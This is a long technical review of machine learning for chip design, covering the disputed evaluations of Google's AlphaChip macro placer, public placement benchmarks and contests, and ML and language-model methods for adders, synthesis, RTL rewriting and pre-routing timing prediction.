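*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) appeared as a preprint in June 2023 and in final form in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. It contains no new experiments. Markov checks the claims in the *Nature* paper against the internal draft and the 2023 San Diego study, and concludes that the method did not improve on existing software.

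Some of Markov's arguments concern the method's design. A program that places macros one by one can't go back and move an earlier one, as annealing and analytical placers can. The proxy cost also contains no timing term, so he doubts that the method caused the timing gains in the *Nature* paper. These are sensible reasons to expect problems, but experiments are needed to show how much they matter.

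Markov also alleges "multiple variants of cherry-picking" and likely leakage of test circuits into the training data. He offers no direct evidence of leakage, but it can't be ruled out because Google keeps its blocks secret. To explain why Google would put inferior layouts in its TPUs, he speculates that the company may have used its method on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed.

Goldie and colleagues object that Markov presents the internal draft as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he co-wrote it, which they say he later admitted on LinkedIn. They also say he failed to disclose a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, though the preprint has an author note mentioning earlier work there. His authorship of the draft matters more, because a reader would take him for an outside judge of two separate teams when one of them was his own. But it doesn't affect the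 San Diego measurements, which anyone can examine without relying on him.

### The authors' objections

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, devote most of their reply to the 2023 San Diego study. The table compares the conditions they object to with those of the *Nature* paper and of the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues. An experience collector is a program that repeatedly places the circuit using the current policy and sends the results to the GPUs, which update the policy.

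| Condition | San Diego, 2023 | *Nature*, 2021 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | Google's released checkpoint; also the group's own pre-training |
| Experience collectors | 26 | 512 | 256 |
| GPUs | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Training on each design | 200 iterations | Up to six hours | Up to 400 iterations, with new attempts after failures |
| Process node | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm or smaller | 45, 12 and 7 nm |
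| Peer review | No | Yes | Yes |

The lack of pre-training is the most serious objection, because learning from earlier chips is the method's main selling point. Goldie and colleagues compare testing without it to judging AlphaGo, the Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. The San Diego group answered in 2023 that Google had released neither the pre-training data nor code for it. The Google authors reply that pre-training only means running the same code on several circuits.

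They also looked at the four training curves that the San Diego group had published. On two designs, training had gone wrong partway through, and on the other two the policy was still improving when the run ended. They argue that congestion appears at lower densities on processes below 10 nanometres, so the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting for older processes.

They make several smaller points. The conference did not peer-review invited papers such as this one. The San Diego group rewrote parts of the code, which might have introduced errors, and did not share the netlists needed to repeat its main results. The Cadence placer was closed-source software that came out "years after our method was published". Google's method still beat RePlAce, which they regard as the state of the art in 2020.

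### The 2025 re-evaluation

Cheng and colleagues reran their study with a February 2025 version of Google's code. They used the same three designs in three processes, for a total of nine cases. One process was ASAP7, an open academic model of a 7-nanometre technology. After each method placed the macros, a Cadence tool completed the layout, including detailed routing. The *Nature* paper's measurements had stopped at global routing.

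The table shows one case, BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, with WNS and TNS again given as shortfalls. One GPU again counts as ten CPUs.

| Method | Wirelength (million µm) | Power (W) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 47.8 | 4.82 | 205 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned from Google's checkpoint | 33.2 | 4.57 | 230 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
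| Annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 230 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4.49 | 191 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4.47 | 97 | 322 | 1.263 | – |
| Cadence placer | 23.1 | 4.43 | 144 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |

The Cadence placer produced layouts with 30% less wire than those from fine-tuned AlphaChip, using about one eight-thousandth as much computation. People at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego made the human layouts, spending less than 12 hours on each design.

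BlackParrot was one of AlphaChip's worse results, but the overall pattern was similar. The Cadence placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and was 2% behind annealing in the ninth. Annealing beat fine-tuned AlphaChip on wirelength in seven cases and on proxy cost in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final metrics in five of six cases. AlphaChip did best on MemPool Group, where at 45 nanometres it used 2% less wire than annealing and had a lower proxy cost.

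AlphaChip did better on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that it beat annealing on TNS in six of the nine cases, although their table appears to show five. Either count is close to an even split, and timing varies a lot between runs. On Ariane in ASAP7, for example, fine-tuned AlphaChip beat annealing with a TNS shortfall of 105 nanoseconds against 141. But when the group ran annealing on that design with ten random seeds, the average shortfall was 94, and the run used in the main comparison was the worst of the ten. AlphaChip trained from scratch varied even more, with shortfalls of 164, 228 and 355 in three runs with the same seed.

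Wirelength varied much less than timing across the same repeated runs. Annealing averaged 11% less wire than AlphaChip trained from scratch, a difference several times the usual variation between runs. This is good evidence that annealing gives shorter wires on this design, but the timing results don't clearly favour either method.

### How the objections hold up

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, starting from Google's checkpoint cut AlphaChip's wirelength by 31% compared with training from scratch. The San Diego group also made larger circuits by joining copies of the Ariane design that Google had published for a 7-nanometre process. Pre-training cut the estimated wirelength by 36% with two copies. With four copies, which have 532 macros, training from scratch failed in three attempts, but the pre-trained policy converged.

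The 2023 study therefore understated what AlphaChip can do on large designs, but pre-training did not change the ranking. On the 532-macro design, annealing produced 12% less estimated wirelength than pre-trained AlphaChip. Annealing took 10 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 189 hours on eight GPUs and several CPU servers. Google has said it used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, so this size is a fair test. Annealing's lead narrowed slightly as the design grew, from 14% on a single copy to 12% on four.

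Pre-training was less useful on Ariane, a small design, where policies trained from scratch took about as long to reach a good placement as pre-trained ones. In an earlier follow-up paper, Google researchers had reported that starting from scratch took five times longer. The San Diego group also pre-trained its own policies on flipped and shifted versions of the target design, following Google's instructions. These ended up worse than those that started from Google's checkpoint.

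The objections about computing power have weaker support. Google's follow-up paper recommends eight GPUs with a batch size of 1,024 placements, and both the San Diego group and the *Nature* team used that batch size. According to the same paper, extra collectors speed up training without changing the final quality. Goldie and colleagues cite an experiment from that paper in which more GPUs gave better placements, but the experiment used at most eight. The San Diego group gave its runs more time because they were slower than Google's.

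Google had published the components of its own best result for the 7-nanometre Ariane, which allows a direct check on whether the San Diego group ran the code properly. Those components give a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego group got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the checkpoint, both lower, and therefore better, than Google's figure. Annealing got 0.750, with 14% less estimated wirelength than the fine-tuned policy. These numbers would be hard to explain by a faulty setup.

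Convergence is harder to judge. Doubling the iterations gave the policy more chance to converge, but identical runs on the same machine with the same seed did not always do so. Cheng and colleagues restarted failed runs at least twice in most cases. They don't know the cause, so a Google engineer with more experience with the code might get it to converge more often.

The results at 7 nanometres resembled those at 45 and 12, so old process nodes don't explain AlphaChip's losses. However, Google's Ariane files lack the timing and layout information needed for a full run, so the group could compare only estimated wirelength and proxy cost on that design. The final timing and power figures at 7 nanometres all come from the academic process, which no factory uses.

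Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of the Cadence placer on Ariane in ASAP7 to see whether it had simply improved since 2020. The 2019 version, which predates Google's first preprint, needed 13% less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip, although its TNS was worse. The 2021 version used only 4% less wire than the 2019 version. The test covered only one design, but it is good evidence that a better placer, at least for wirelength, was already on the market when Google published its method.

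Another result favours Google. In 2023, the San Diego group found up to 10% less wirelength when rough cell positions from a commercial tool guided the clustering. The effect did not recur in 2025. On Ariane in ASAP7, the run that used those positions had 5% more wirelength than the run without them. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences mean little, but the claim that AlphaChip depends on the commercial tool's positions is now much weaker.

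The later paper also went through two rounds of peer review before *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design* accepted it in December 2025. The group published its scripts and designs, used Google's compiled code to calculate the final proxy costs, and thanked several outsiders for reproducing its annealing results. A 2024 version of RePlAce produced shorter wires than fine-tuned AlphaChip in most of the nine cases and never took more than an hour on one processor thread.

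Cheng and colleagues go too far in listing the remaining gap for every objection as "None". Nobody outside Google has tested the method on TPU blocks, pre-trained it on Google's data or run it with the 16 GPUs used in the *Nature* paper. The checkpoint was trained on TPU blocks, so it may help more on new TPU blocks than on BlackParrot. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer option in Google's code that places the cell clusters with DREAMPlace, because they wanted to test the original method. Goldie and colleagues recommend that option, so the study may understate what the current software can do.

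On public designs, AlphaChip does not beat the best existing tools, and it takes far more computing power to run. Google's blind study suggests it could still do better on the company's own blocks, but that evidence is private. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results in a journal or conference.

### The proxy cost and the finished layout

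Part of the difficulty may lie in the score that AlphaChip optimises. To see how well the proxy cost predicts the finished layout, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane in ASAP7 and completed them all. They then calculated the Kendall rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final metric. This takes every pair of placements and computes

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

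| Final metric | Correlation with proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.32 |
| TNS | 0.09 |
| Standard-cell area | 0.06 |
| WNS | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that the placement with the lower proxy cost also has less wire in 70% of pairs. For WNS, the placement with the lower proxy cost is better in about 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With 30 placements, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.1 in either direction, so the timing figures are compatible with no relation.

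Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar test in the 2023 study because it included only placements with a proxy cost below 0.9. The new test also has a cutoff, at 1.0, which probably lowers the correlations, since any score looks less informative when the candidates are similar. Goldie and colleagues also point out that language models learn by predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to what people want from them, and that an Nvidia team found similar proxies did track final metrics.

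The cutoff is less of a problem than it seems, because an optimiser mostly chooses between placements that are already good. The BlackParrot results also cover a wider range, and there the proxy cost predicted timing poorly. The annealing layout had the lowest proxy cost of the six and the worst TNS, while the human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, because it would still optimise the same score.

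### Proceedings at *Nature*, in court and at the ACM

Google fired Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower laws, alleging fraud in the research. In an amended complaint from February 2023, he says that flaws in the project tilted the comparison towards reinforcement learning and that a fair test gave "decidedly mixed" results, according to Communications of the ACM. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. The court refused to dismiss the case in 2023, which let the claims go forward without deciding whether they are true. Accounts of the dispute from 2026 mention no verdict or settlement.

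On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports. Kahng had changed his assessment after learning more about the methods.

The investigation included a second round of peer review and ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which a *Nature* editor told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the note and published the authors' addendum. The editors gave no public explanation for letting the paper stand, and they made the decision more than a year before the updated San Diego study appeared. Markov maintains in his article that the addendum resolves none of the major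 concerns.

The ACM, which publishes *Communications of the ACM*, has since received complaints about Markov's article. In December 2024, the magazine's editor-in-chief invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. By 2026, the ACM had reportedly attached an expression of concern to the article, warning readers of an open investigation into its content and the transparency of its disclosure. The article does not seem to have carried this notice in September 2025. The ACM has not announced a finding.

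## Public benchmarks and contests for chip placement

A shared public test would have settled much of the AlphaChip dispute sooner. Such a test needs designs that anyone can download, a strong conventional placer to compare against, and similar computing time for every method. Testers have to complete the layouts and measure power, timing and area, because quick estimates predict timing poorly. They also need to repeat the runs, because timing can vary a lot between identical ones. The layouts should be public so that other people can recompute the scores.

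Few comparisons meet these conditions. Companies treat their designs as trade secrets, and factories share process details only under confidentiality agreements, so academics seldom have a modern chip or process to test on. Licences for commercial EDA tools have also traditionally forbidden customers to publish comparisons or the scripts that ran the tools. In 2022 Cadence and Synopsys relaxed these terms for academic researchers, which allowed the San Diego group to post its scripts for Cadence's software. Anyone with a licence can now repeat those runs, but the relaxed terms don't give researchers general permission to publish rankings.

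### The main test sets

Most papers on placement use one or more of four public collections.

| Test set | What it contains | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ICCAD04 | 18 circuits adapted from ones IBM released in 1998; 17 have macros, 246 to 537 each | Old circuits with no timing data, so papers report wirelength or proxy cost |
| ISPD 2005 | Eight larger circuits from a placement contest | No timing data; the contest fixed the macros in place |
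| ICCAD 2015 | The "superblue" circuits, with timing data | Papers often stop at global routing |
| MacroPlacement | The San Diego group's repository: Ariane, BlackParrot, MemPool and others, with scripts and baseline results | Few designs, some nearly identical; open process files stand in for a factory's |

The macros in the ISPD 2005 benchmarks are fixed, but many learned placers are designed to place macros. Developers of these placers must first make the macros movable, so the resulting wirelengths cannot be compared with those from the contest.

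Near-duplicate circuits can make a learned method seem to generalise better than it does. The repository has two versions of the Ariane processor core, with 133 and 136 memories. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the first version to recognise where an expert would put each macro, and it did almost as well on the second. When they trained the same kind of model on one superblue circuit and tested it on a quite different one, its accuracy fell considerably.

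### ChiPBench

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark that scores placers on the finished layout. It has 20 circuits, including general-purpose processors, graphics processors and AI accelerators. The team ran six placement algorithms on them and called the final power, performance and area (PPA) "unsatisfactory". The paper uses "AI-based" broadly, since the six include not only MaskPlace and ChiPFormer, which use reinforcement learning, but also the analytical placer DREAMPlace.

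All six placers degraded PPA, which Chen and Han attribute to the near-zero correlation between HPWL and final timing. The benchmark's developers also say that the algorithms tend to overlook regularity and dataflow, the route data takes from block to block. Engineers line macros up neatly, partly to avoid notches and dead space that later steps cannot use well. HPWL doesn't directly measure regularity or dataflow, which may help explain why the human layout of BlackParrot did so well on timing in San Diego.

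### One placer with two scores

Even wirelength, the simplest of the scores, is hard to compare between papers. *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026), a talk at the International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD), gives the example of ChiPFormer, which pre-trains a neural network on stored placements of other circuits. The 2023 paper that introduced ChiPFormer reports a wirelength of 1.67, but a 2025 paper on a rival method reports 3.35 for ChiPFormer. The confirmed result for RePlAce is about 2.15, so ChiPFormer uses either 22% less wire than RePlAce or 56% more, depending on which paper's figure is used.

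Nobody can check which figure is right, because ChiPFormer's placements are not public. Its developers confirmed that a typo in an exponent made the wirelengths printed in their paper wrong by a factor of about 100. That typo can't explain this gap, because a wrong exponent changes a number only by powers of ten.

Patrick Madden, the talk's senior author, found a similar problem in the late 1990s, when he collected published wirelengths in a spreadsheet and saw that they were inconsistent. Some groups left channels between the rows of cells for wiring and others didn't. Some moved the pads, the fixed connections at the edge of the chip. Differences between file formats alone could change a result fourfold. There was no standard method for computing the numbers, but when Madden asked a dozen groups how they had computed theirs, all of them said they had used the standard method.

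Rana and colleagues find similar faults in recent papers from the AI community: overlapping blocks, moved or missing pads, and wirelengths that count only the macros. Counting only the macros can change a score greatly. For example, if a net joins two macros at (10, 10) and (30, 20) and a standard cell at (70, 60), its HPWL is 60 + 50 = 110, but a program that ignores the cell gets 20 + 10 = 30.

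Scores also depend on whether DREAMPlace can move the macros when it adds the standard cells in the final step. *See it to Place it* (2026), which also tests ChiPFormer, keeps the macros fixed. The original ChiPFormer evaluation let DREAMPlace move them, and it shifted them significantly, so the final score partly measured DREAMPlace. Two careful teams could therefore get quite different numbers for ChiPFormer, though it isn't clear whether this explains the differing figures of 1.67 and 3.35.

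### What contests add

After Madden published his findings in 2001, researchers began to hold contests. Independent experts checked every result in the ISPD contests from 2005 onward, and the placements from the first contest are still available for download.

Contests can also withhold some designs from entrants. In 2023 the chipmaker AMD and a workshop on machine learning for chip design ran a contest for FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. *The 2023 MLCAD FPGA Macro Placement Benchmark Design Suite and Contest Results* (Bustany, Gasparyan and colleagues) reports that 19 teams took part. AMD gave them licences for its commercial layout tool, which completed the routing of every entry. The score combined running time with routing difficulty and left out circuit timing. A team from the University of Texas at Austin had the best typical score on the 140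 public designs, and one from Peking University came third. On 38 hidden designs, the Peking team came first and the Texas team third.

The organisers wanted to encourage machine learning, but the competitive teams mostly used analytical placement and classical optimisation. One team used reinforcement learning to set the parameters of an annealing program. That team entered late, and its program failed on every design.

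### The 2026 macro placement challenge

In 2026 Partcl, a start-up that builds design software for GPUs, and the trading firm Hudson River Trading offered a top prize of $20,000 for a better macro placer. They ranked entries by average proxy cost on the 17 ICCAD04 circuits with macros, weighting density and congestion at 0.5 each. Every entry ran on the same machine, with 16 processor cores and one GPU, for at most an hour per circuit. Macros could not overlap. The rules allowed any method, including training on the test circuits, but banned commercial placers and solutions written for a particular circuit.

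For the second round, the organisers planned to run the top seven entries through the full OpenROAD flow on 45-nanometre designs, including one or two hidden designs. To win the top prize, an entry had to beat both baselines, simulated annealing and RePlAce, on worst negative slack (WNS), total negative slack (TNS) and area.

| Method | Average proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Archgen, the eventual leader | 0.951 |
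| Klein-4, the leader in early June | 0.985 |
| RePlAce | 1.458 |
| Simulated annealing | 2.125 |
| Demonstration program that fills rows with macros | 2.211 |

The annealing baseline is surprisingly weak here. It beat the demonstration program by only 4%, even though that program does nothing to shorten wires. RePlAce is the stronger baseline on these circuits, although annealing had a much lower proxy cost than RePlAce on BlackParrot in the San Diego tests.

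The judges' checks changed some results. One team reported a score of 1.36, but the judges measured 1.54. They also disqualified an early entry from Archgen because two macros overlapped on one of the 17 circuits. Naveen Venkat explains in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that the official scorer rounds coordinates more coarsely than the team's own software, so macros that just cleared each other could overlap when scored. The team added small gaps and resubmitted.

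The winning method of the proxy round combines an analytical placer with a local search. It generates many starting layouts, some with Xplace, an open-source analytical placer that runs on GPUs, and others by spreading out an existing layout to leave room for wires. The program scores them and keeps the best few. It then proposes moves of single macros or cell clusters and accepts a move only if it lowers the proxy cost. To save time, it recomputes only the nets and grid squares that a move affects. In the GPU runs that Venkat logged, the program tried 11.7 million moves and accepted 2% of them. The account mentions no neural network trained on earlier circuits.

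Archgen's score is 35% below RePlAce's, but this isn't a 35% better layout. RePlAce minimises wirelength and crowding, while the entrants worked directly on the contest's formula. In one late version of Archgen's program, the average wirelength was 0.076, the density 0.519 and the congestion 1.252, so the proxy cost was

0.076 + 0.5 × 0.519 + 0.5 × 1.252 = 0.962

Congestion made up 65% of that total and wirelength 8%. The team noticed this early and focused on congestion. It also kept only changes to its program that lowered the average over the same 17 public circuits, which risks overfitting. By early June, 73 entries, many from students and many not yet verified, had scores below RePlAce's.

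The full-flow round was meant to test whether any of this work improves a chip. The organisers had posted no results from it by early June, and Archgen's account covers only the proxy round. Proxy scores are a poor predictor of the full-flow results, especially as the top six teams on the June leaderboard were within 1.4% of one another.

### Learned placers since AlphaChip

Researchers who still work on reinforcement learning for placement increasingly blame the reward. Chen and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei, argue that regularity and other things experts care about are too hard to write down as a formula, so they learn a reward from finished layouts instead. They collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single circuit and treated each one as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time. At each step they paired the expert's position, a_e, with a random legal one, a_r.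 A neural network r then learned to score the expert's choice higher by maximising the average of

log σ(r(s, a_e) − r(s, a_r)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here, s is the layout so far, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability that the expert's position is the better one. The probability is 50% if the two positions score the same and 88% if the expert's scores 2 points higher. A small penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. The learned score is then used as the reward for training an ordinary placement policy.

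On the circuits used for training, the resulting layouts were about as good as the experts'. But the version trained on pairs of expert and random positions overfitted. It recognised expert moves almost perfectly, which is fairly easy because random positions are usually bad, yet its routing and timing on Ariane were worse than those of a second version trained on whole sequences of expert moves. On unseen superblue circuits, the second version's congestion was the lowest or close to the lowest of all methods tested, including DREAMPlace. It also did well on TNS but ranked lower on WNS.

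In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) hand-code some of engineers' expertise into their method. It favours positions near the edge of the block, keeps related macros together and follows the dataflow. It then uses preference optimisation to imitate how engineers revise a layout, comparing the timing of completed layouts and adjusting the policy towards the better ones. On average, TNS was 33% better and WNS 8% better than with the runner-up, in a comparison that included analytical placers. This is the best evidence so far for a learned macro placer, since it concerns timing and not just wirelength. However, all eight team members also worked on the imitation study, so the two results are not independent.

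There is less evidence for other approaches. Diffusion methods, borrowed from image generation, start from random positions and move all the macros together over many steps, so they can correct an early mistake. The 2025 paper that gave ChiPFormer a score of 3.35 is about a diffusion method, but a placer could comfortably beat that score and still need far more wire than RePlAce.

Language models can guide a search without placing anything themselves. In *See it to Place it*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts images and text, guides ChiPFormer through 2,000 attempts per circuit. One earlier example in the prompt was enough to produce better placements. But an improvement on ChiPFormer doesn't show that the combination beats a good analytical placer.

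Other researchers keep an analytical placer and use machine learning to set its objectives. Chen and Han train a network to predict timing after routing, and the placer uses the prediction's gradients to improve timing, as it already does to reduce wirelength. GOALPlace, which appears in SIGDA's *2025 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) Table of Content* (2025), learns from a commercial tool's finished layouts how densely to pack the cells in each region. Its developers report that an academic placer with these targets matched or beat the quality of commercial tools. This approach seems the more promising one because it keeps the speed of analytical placement and tries to improve the score the placer optimizes, which the San Diego and ChiPBench results showed to be inadequate. So far, though, only the teams that built these methods have tested them.

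## Controlled experiments in logic optimisation, routing and timing prediction

Outside macro placement, researchers use machine learning in two ways. Some programs search for a better circuit and run a real EDA tool on the candidates, so a bad candidate wastes only computing time. Others predict the result of a slow step such as routing, so that engineers can put off running it. A bad prediction can do much more harm, because nobody notices it until the slow step runs.

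### Searching for better adders

To add two binary numbers, a circuit has to know for each column whether a carry arrives from the columns to its right. Working this out one column at a time is slow. A faster adder describes a group of neighbouring columns with two bits. G is 1 if the group produces a carry on its own, and P is 1 if the group would pass on a carry from the right. If (G1, P1) describes one group and (G0, P0) the group to its right, the two together have

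G = G1 or (P1 and G0)

P = P1 and P0

A prefix graph is a plan for these combinations, with one node for each. The adder needs G for columns 0 to i, for every i, but the designer can choose how to build up the groups. With four columns, one plan adds a column at a time: 0–1, then 0–2, then 0–3. Each of its three nodes must wait for the one before, so there are three levels of delay. Another plan forms 0–1 and 2–3 at the same time, then uses them to form 0–2 and 0–3. It has two levels but needs four nodes, and therefore more area. For 64 columns, the first plan has 63 nodes in 63 levels and the second has 192 nodes in six levels. A huge number of other plans offer compromises between the two.

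The numbers of nodes and levels are only a rough guide to the finished adder. In the six-level plan, one node drives 32 others, so the synthesis tool has to enlarge gates or add buffers. Nvidia's *PrefixRL* (2022) found that the graphs with the best simple scores performed worse than others after synthesis.

Nvidia's system therefore uses reinforcement learning, with an agent that learns from the results of a real synthesis tool. At each step, the agent adds or removes one node in the graph. Software repairs the graph if it would no longer add correctly, then turns it into gates. A physical synthesis tool sizes the gates and inserts buffers, and the reward is the improvement in area and delay. The agent's neural network estimates how much improvement each possible edit would bring, both immediately and through later edits. The team trained several agents that weighted area and delay differently,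 which gave a range of adders from small to fast.

This is practical because synthesising a 64-bit adder takes about 35 seconds, whereas evaluating one of AlphaChip's placements can take days. Training still required a lot of computation. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that training for 64-bit adders took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs for each GPU. If that ratio held throughout, training also used about eight million CPU-hours.

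At the same delay, the adders took up to 16.0% less area than existing designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2% less at 64 bits. They took up to 25% less area than adders from a leading commercial EDA tool. Nvidia also says its Hopper GPU architecture contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

The 64-bit adder that Nvidia illustrates covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.4 square millimetres of the H100, a Hopper chip of 814 square millimetres, so the area saved is negligible for the chip as a whole. The gain in speed could matter more, since adders often lie on slow paths, but Nvidia gives no chip-wide figure for speed or power.

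### Choosing the order of synthesis commands

Synthesis tools improve a circuit through a sequence of commands, often called a recipe. The order matters because each command changes the circuit that the next one works on. *The Art of Beating the Odds with Predictor-Guided Random Design Space Exploration*, a 2025 paper, starts from a system that picks one of 30 options at random at every step. Ten steps allow 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences.

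The improved version uses a predictor to estimate the circuit's size after each option and is more likely to choose options with smaller predicted sizes. The synthesis tool then carries out the chosen option, so a wrong prediction wastes only one step. Several searches run in parallel, and the program periodically restarts them from the best circuit found so far.

Predictors like this need many examples. *OpenABC-D* (2021), a public dataset of synthesis runs, took more than 200,000 hours of computing to create. What a model learns from one set of circuits may not help much with another. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that models often generalise poorly across circuits and tools and need frequent retraining.

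Language models may avoid some of this retraining. In *SynAct* (2026), a language-model agent reads the synthesis tool's reports and picks the next command. All the methods compared start from the same initial synthesis of each design, which is a useful control.

*RTLScout* (2026) tests how much command tuning adds when agents also rewrite the code. One agent rewrites the RTL, a program tries different arithmetic structures, and another agent tunes the commands of ABC, a widely used open-source synthesis program. The tuning reduced area by 17% beyond what the other two achieved. To check whether extra computing time alone could explain the gains, the team also ran high-effort conventional synthesis on the original design with the same amount of computing. This did not match the results achieved with the agents.

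### Rewriting the RTL

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests score each version. Google applied it to the Verilog for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. The system proposed a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 1,020 and fits in 10 bits, so a design that stored it in 12 would waste two.

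TPU designers checked the rewrite, and Google put it into an upcoming chip. Synthesis tools later in the flow made the same saving independently, so the rewrite probably made little difference to the finished silicon. It did show that a language model could make a correct edit to production code.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean mentioned a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The announcement gives no area or power figures, and it is unclear whether this is the circuit from 2025.

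There are more numbers in the work of Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*. They train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each design it has to improve. The model receives the reference code with its measured area, delay and power, and usually an earlier attempt with its own measurements. It then writes new versions. Each one has to compile and pass a simulation before the open-source tool Yosys synthesises it. The measure to beat is

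M = area × delay × power

and the main part of the reward is the reference's M divided by the new version's. After each round, the program adjusts the model's weights towards the better versions and keeps those versions as starting points. With 16 attempts in each of 100 rounds, a design gets about 1,600 attempts.

On the 44 small benchmark designs that every compared method could complete, M fell by a geometric mean of 65.1%, against 26.1% for the best earlier agent. The 65.1% reduction is equivalent to area, delay and power each falling by about 30%, if all three fell equally. But Zhou and colleagues took the earlier agents' results from another paper, where those agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effects of a different language model and a different amount of search.

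The benchmark's reference designs may also have been easy to improve. A unit from the floating-point hardware of the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor, is a better test, and the product of its area and delay fell by 59.4%. That is a very large gain for production code, but it comes from one run on one unit. The reward also relies on simulation tests, so a version that mishandles an untested case could score well, and an equivalence checker would be a stronger safeguard against such errors.

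### Language models that rewrite the tools

A better synthesis program could help with every circuit, while a better adder helps only where engineers use it. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) gave language-model agents the source code of the synthesis program ABC, which in their version has more than 1.2 million lines. One agent worked on the ordering of commands, another on simplifying the logic and a third on mapping it to cells. These three agents and the one that planned their work all used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

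In each cycle, the agents edit the code and compile it. An equivalence checker then proves that the modified program preserves the logic of every test circuit. Once this check passes, the system measures the results using eight command flows and the academic 7-nanometre process. It keeps improvements and reverses changes that make the results worse. Each cycle took two to three hours on 87 machines and cost $60 to $80 in language-model use. Model use for the whole project cost about $2,400.

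The study's ablation shows where the gains came from. Its score is the average area-delay product relative to a version of ABC with existing research add-ons, so lower is better.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ABC | 1.21 |
| ABC with existing research add-ons | 1.00 |
| With AI-written command ordering only | 0.962 |
| With AI-written logic simplification only | 0.957 |
| With AI-written mapping only | 0.988 |
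| With all three | 0.917 |

Combining the three changes preserves most of their separate gains. If the gains were independent, the combined score would be 0.962 × 0.957 × 0.988 = 0.910, close to the measured 0.917. The agents' total improvement of 8.3% is about half the 17% gained by integrating algorithms people had already published. Yu and Ren found that the agents were good at adjusting thresholds and extending existing heuristics, but failed more often when they attempted entirely new algorithms.

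The same test circuits were used to guide the changes and to measure the final results, so the results may reflect overfitting. They are still notable for such a small budget, and stronger models have come out since. The same approach has already worked on SAT solvers, which equivalence checkers use to decide whether a logical formula can be true. An earlier Nvidia project, SATLUTION, evolved solvers that beat human-written winners of the field's annual competition. Another project, EvoPlace, applies language models to placement algorithms.

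### Predicting timing before routing

The slack of a path depends on when its signal arrives. A timing program works this out gate by gate:

arrival at output = largest value of (arrival at input + delay through gate), over all inputs

It then adds the delay of the wire to the next gate. Before routing, the wire delays and the electrical load that the wires put on the gates are unknown.

*E2ESlack* (Bodhe, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Huawei, uses a graph network that imitates this calculation. Every pin is a node. A link between two gates records the distance between their pins, and a link through a gate carries the factory's delay tables. The network passes information along the links in the order the signal travels, and learns from routed circuits how these features relate to the real delays. A conventional formula then estimates when each signal needs to arrive, which gives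 the slack.

*PreRoutGNN for Timing Prediction with Order Preserving Partition* (2024) notes that the order of travel matters because a path can pass through hundreds of elements. An ordinary graph network with a few rounds of updates uses information from only a short stretch of such a path, but following the whole path lets errors build up. If each of 100 stages is off by 2 picoseconds, the total error is about 20 picoseconds when the errors are random and 200 when they are all in the same direction.

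Bodhe and colleagues used 34 circuits in an open 130-nanometre process. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| | 23 training circuits | 11 unseen circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Average R² for arrival times | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Lowest R² | 0.637 | 0.728 |
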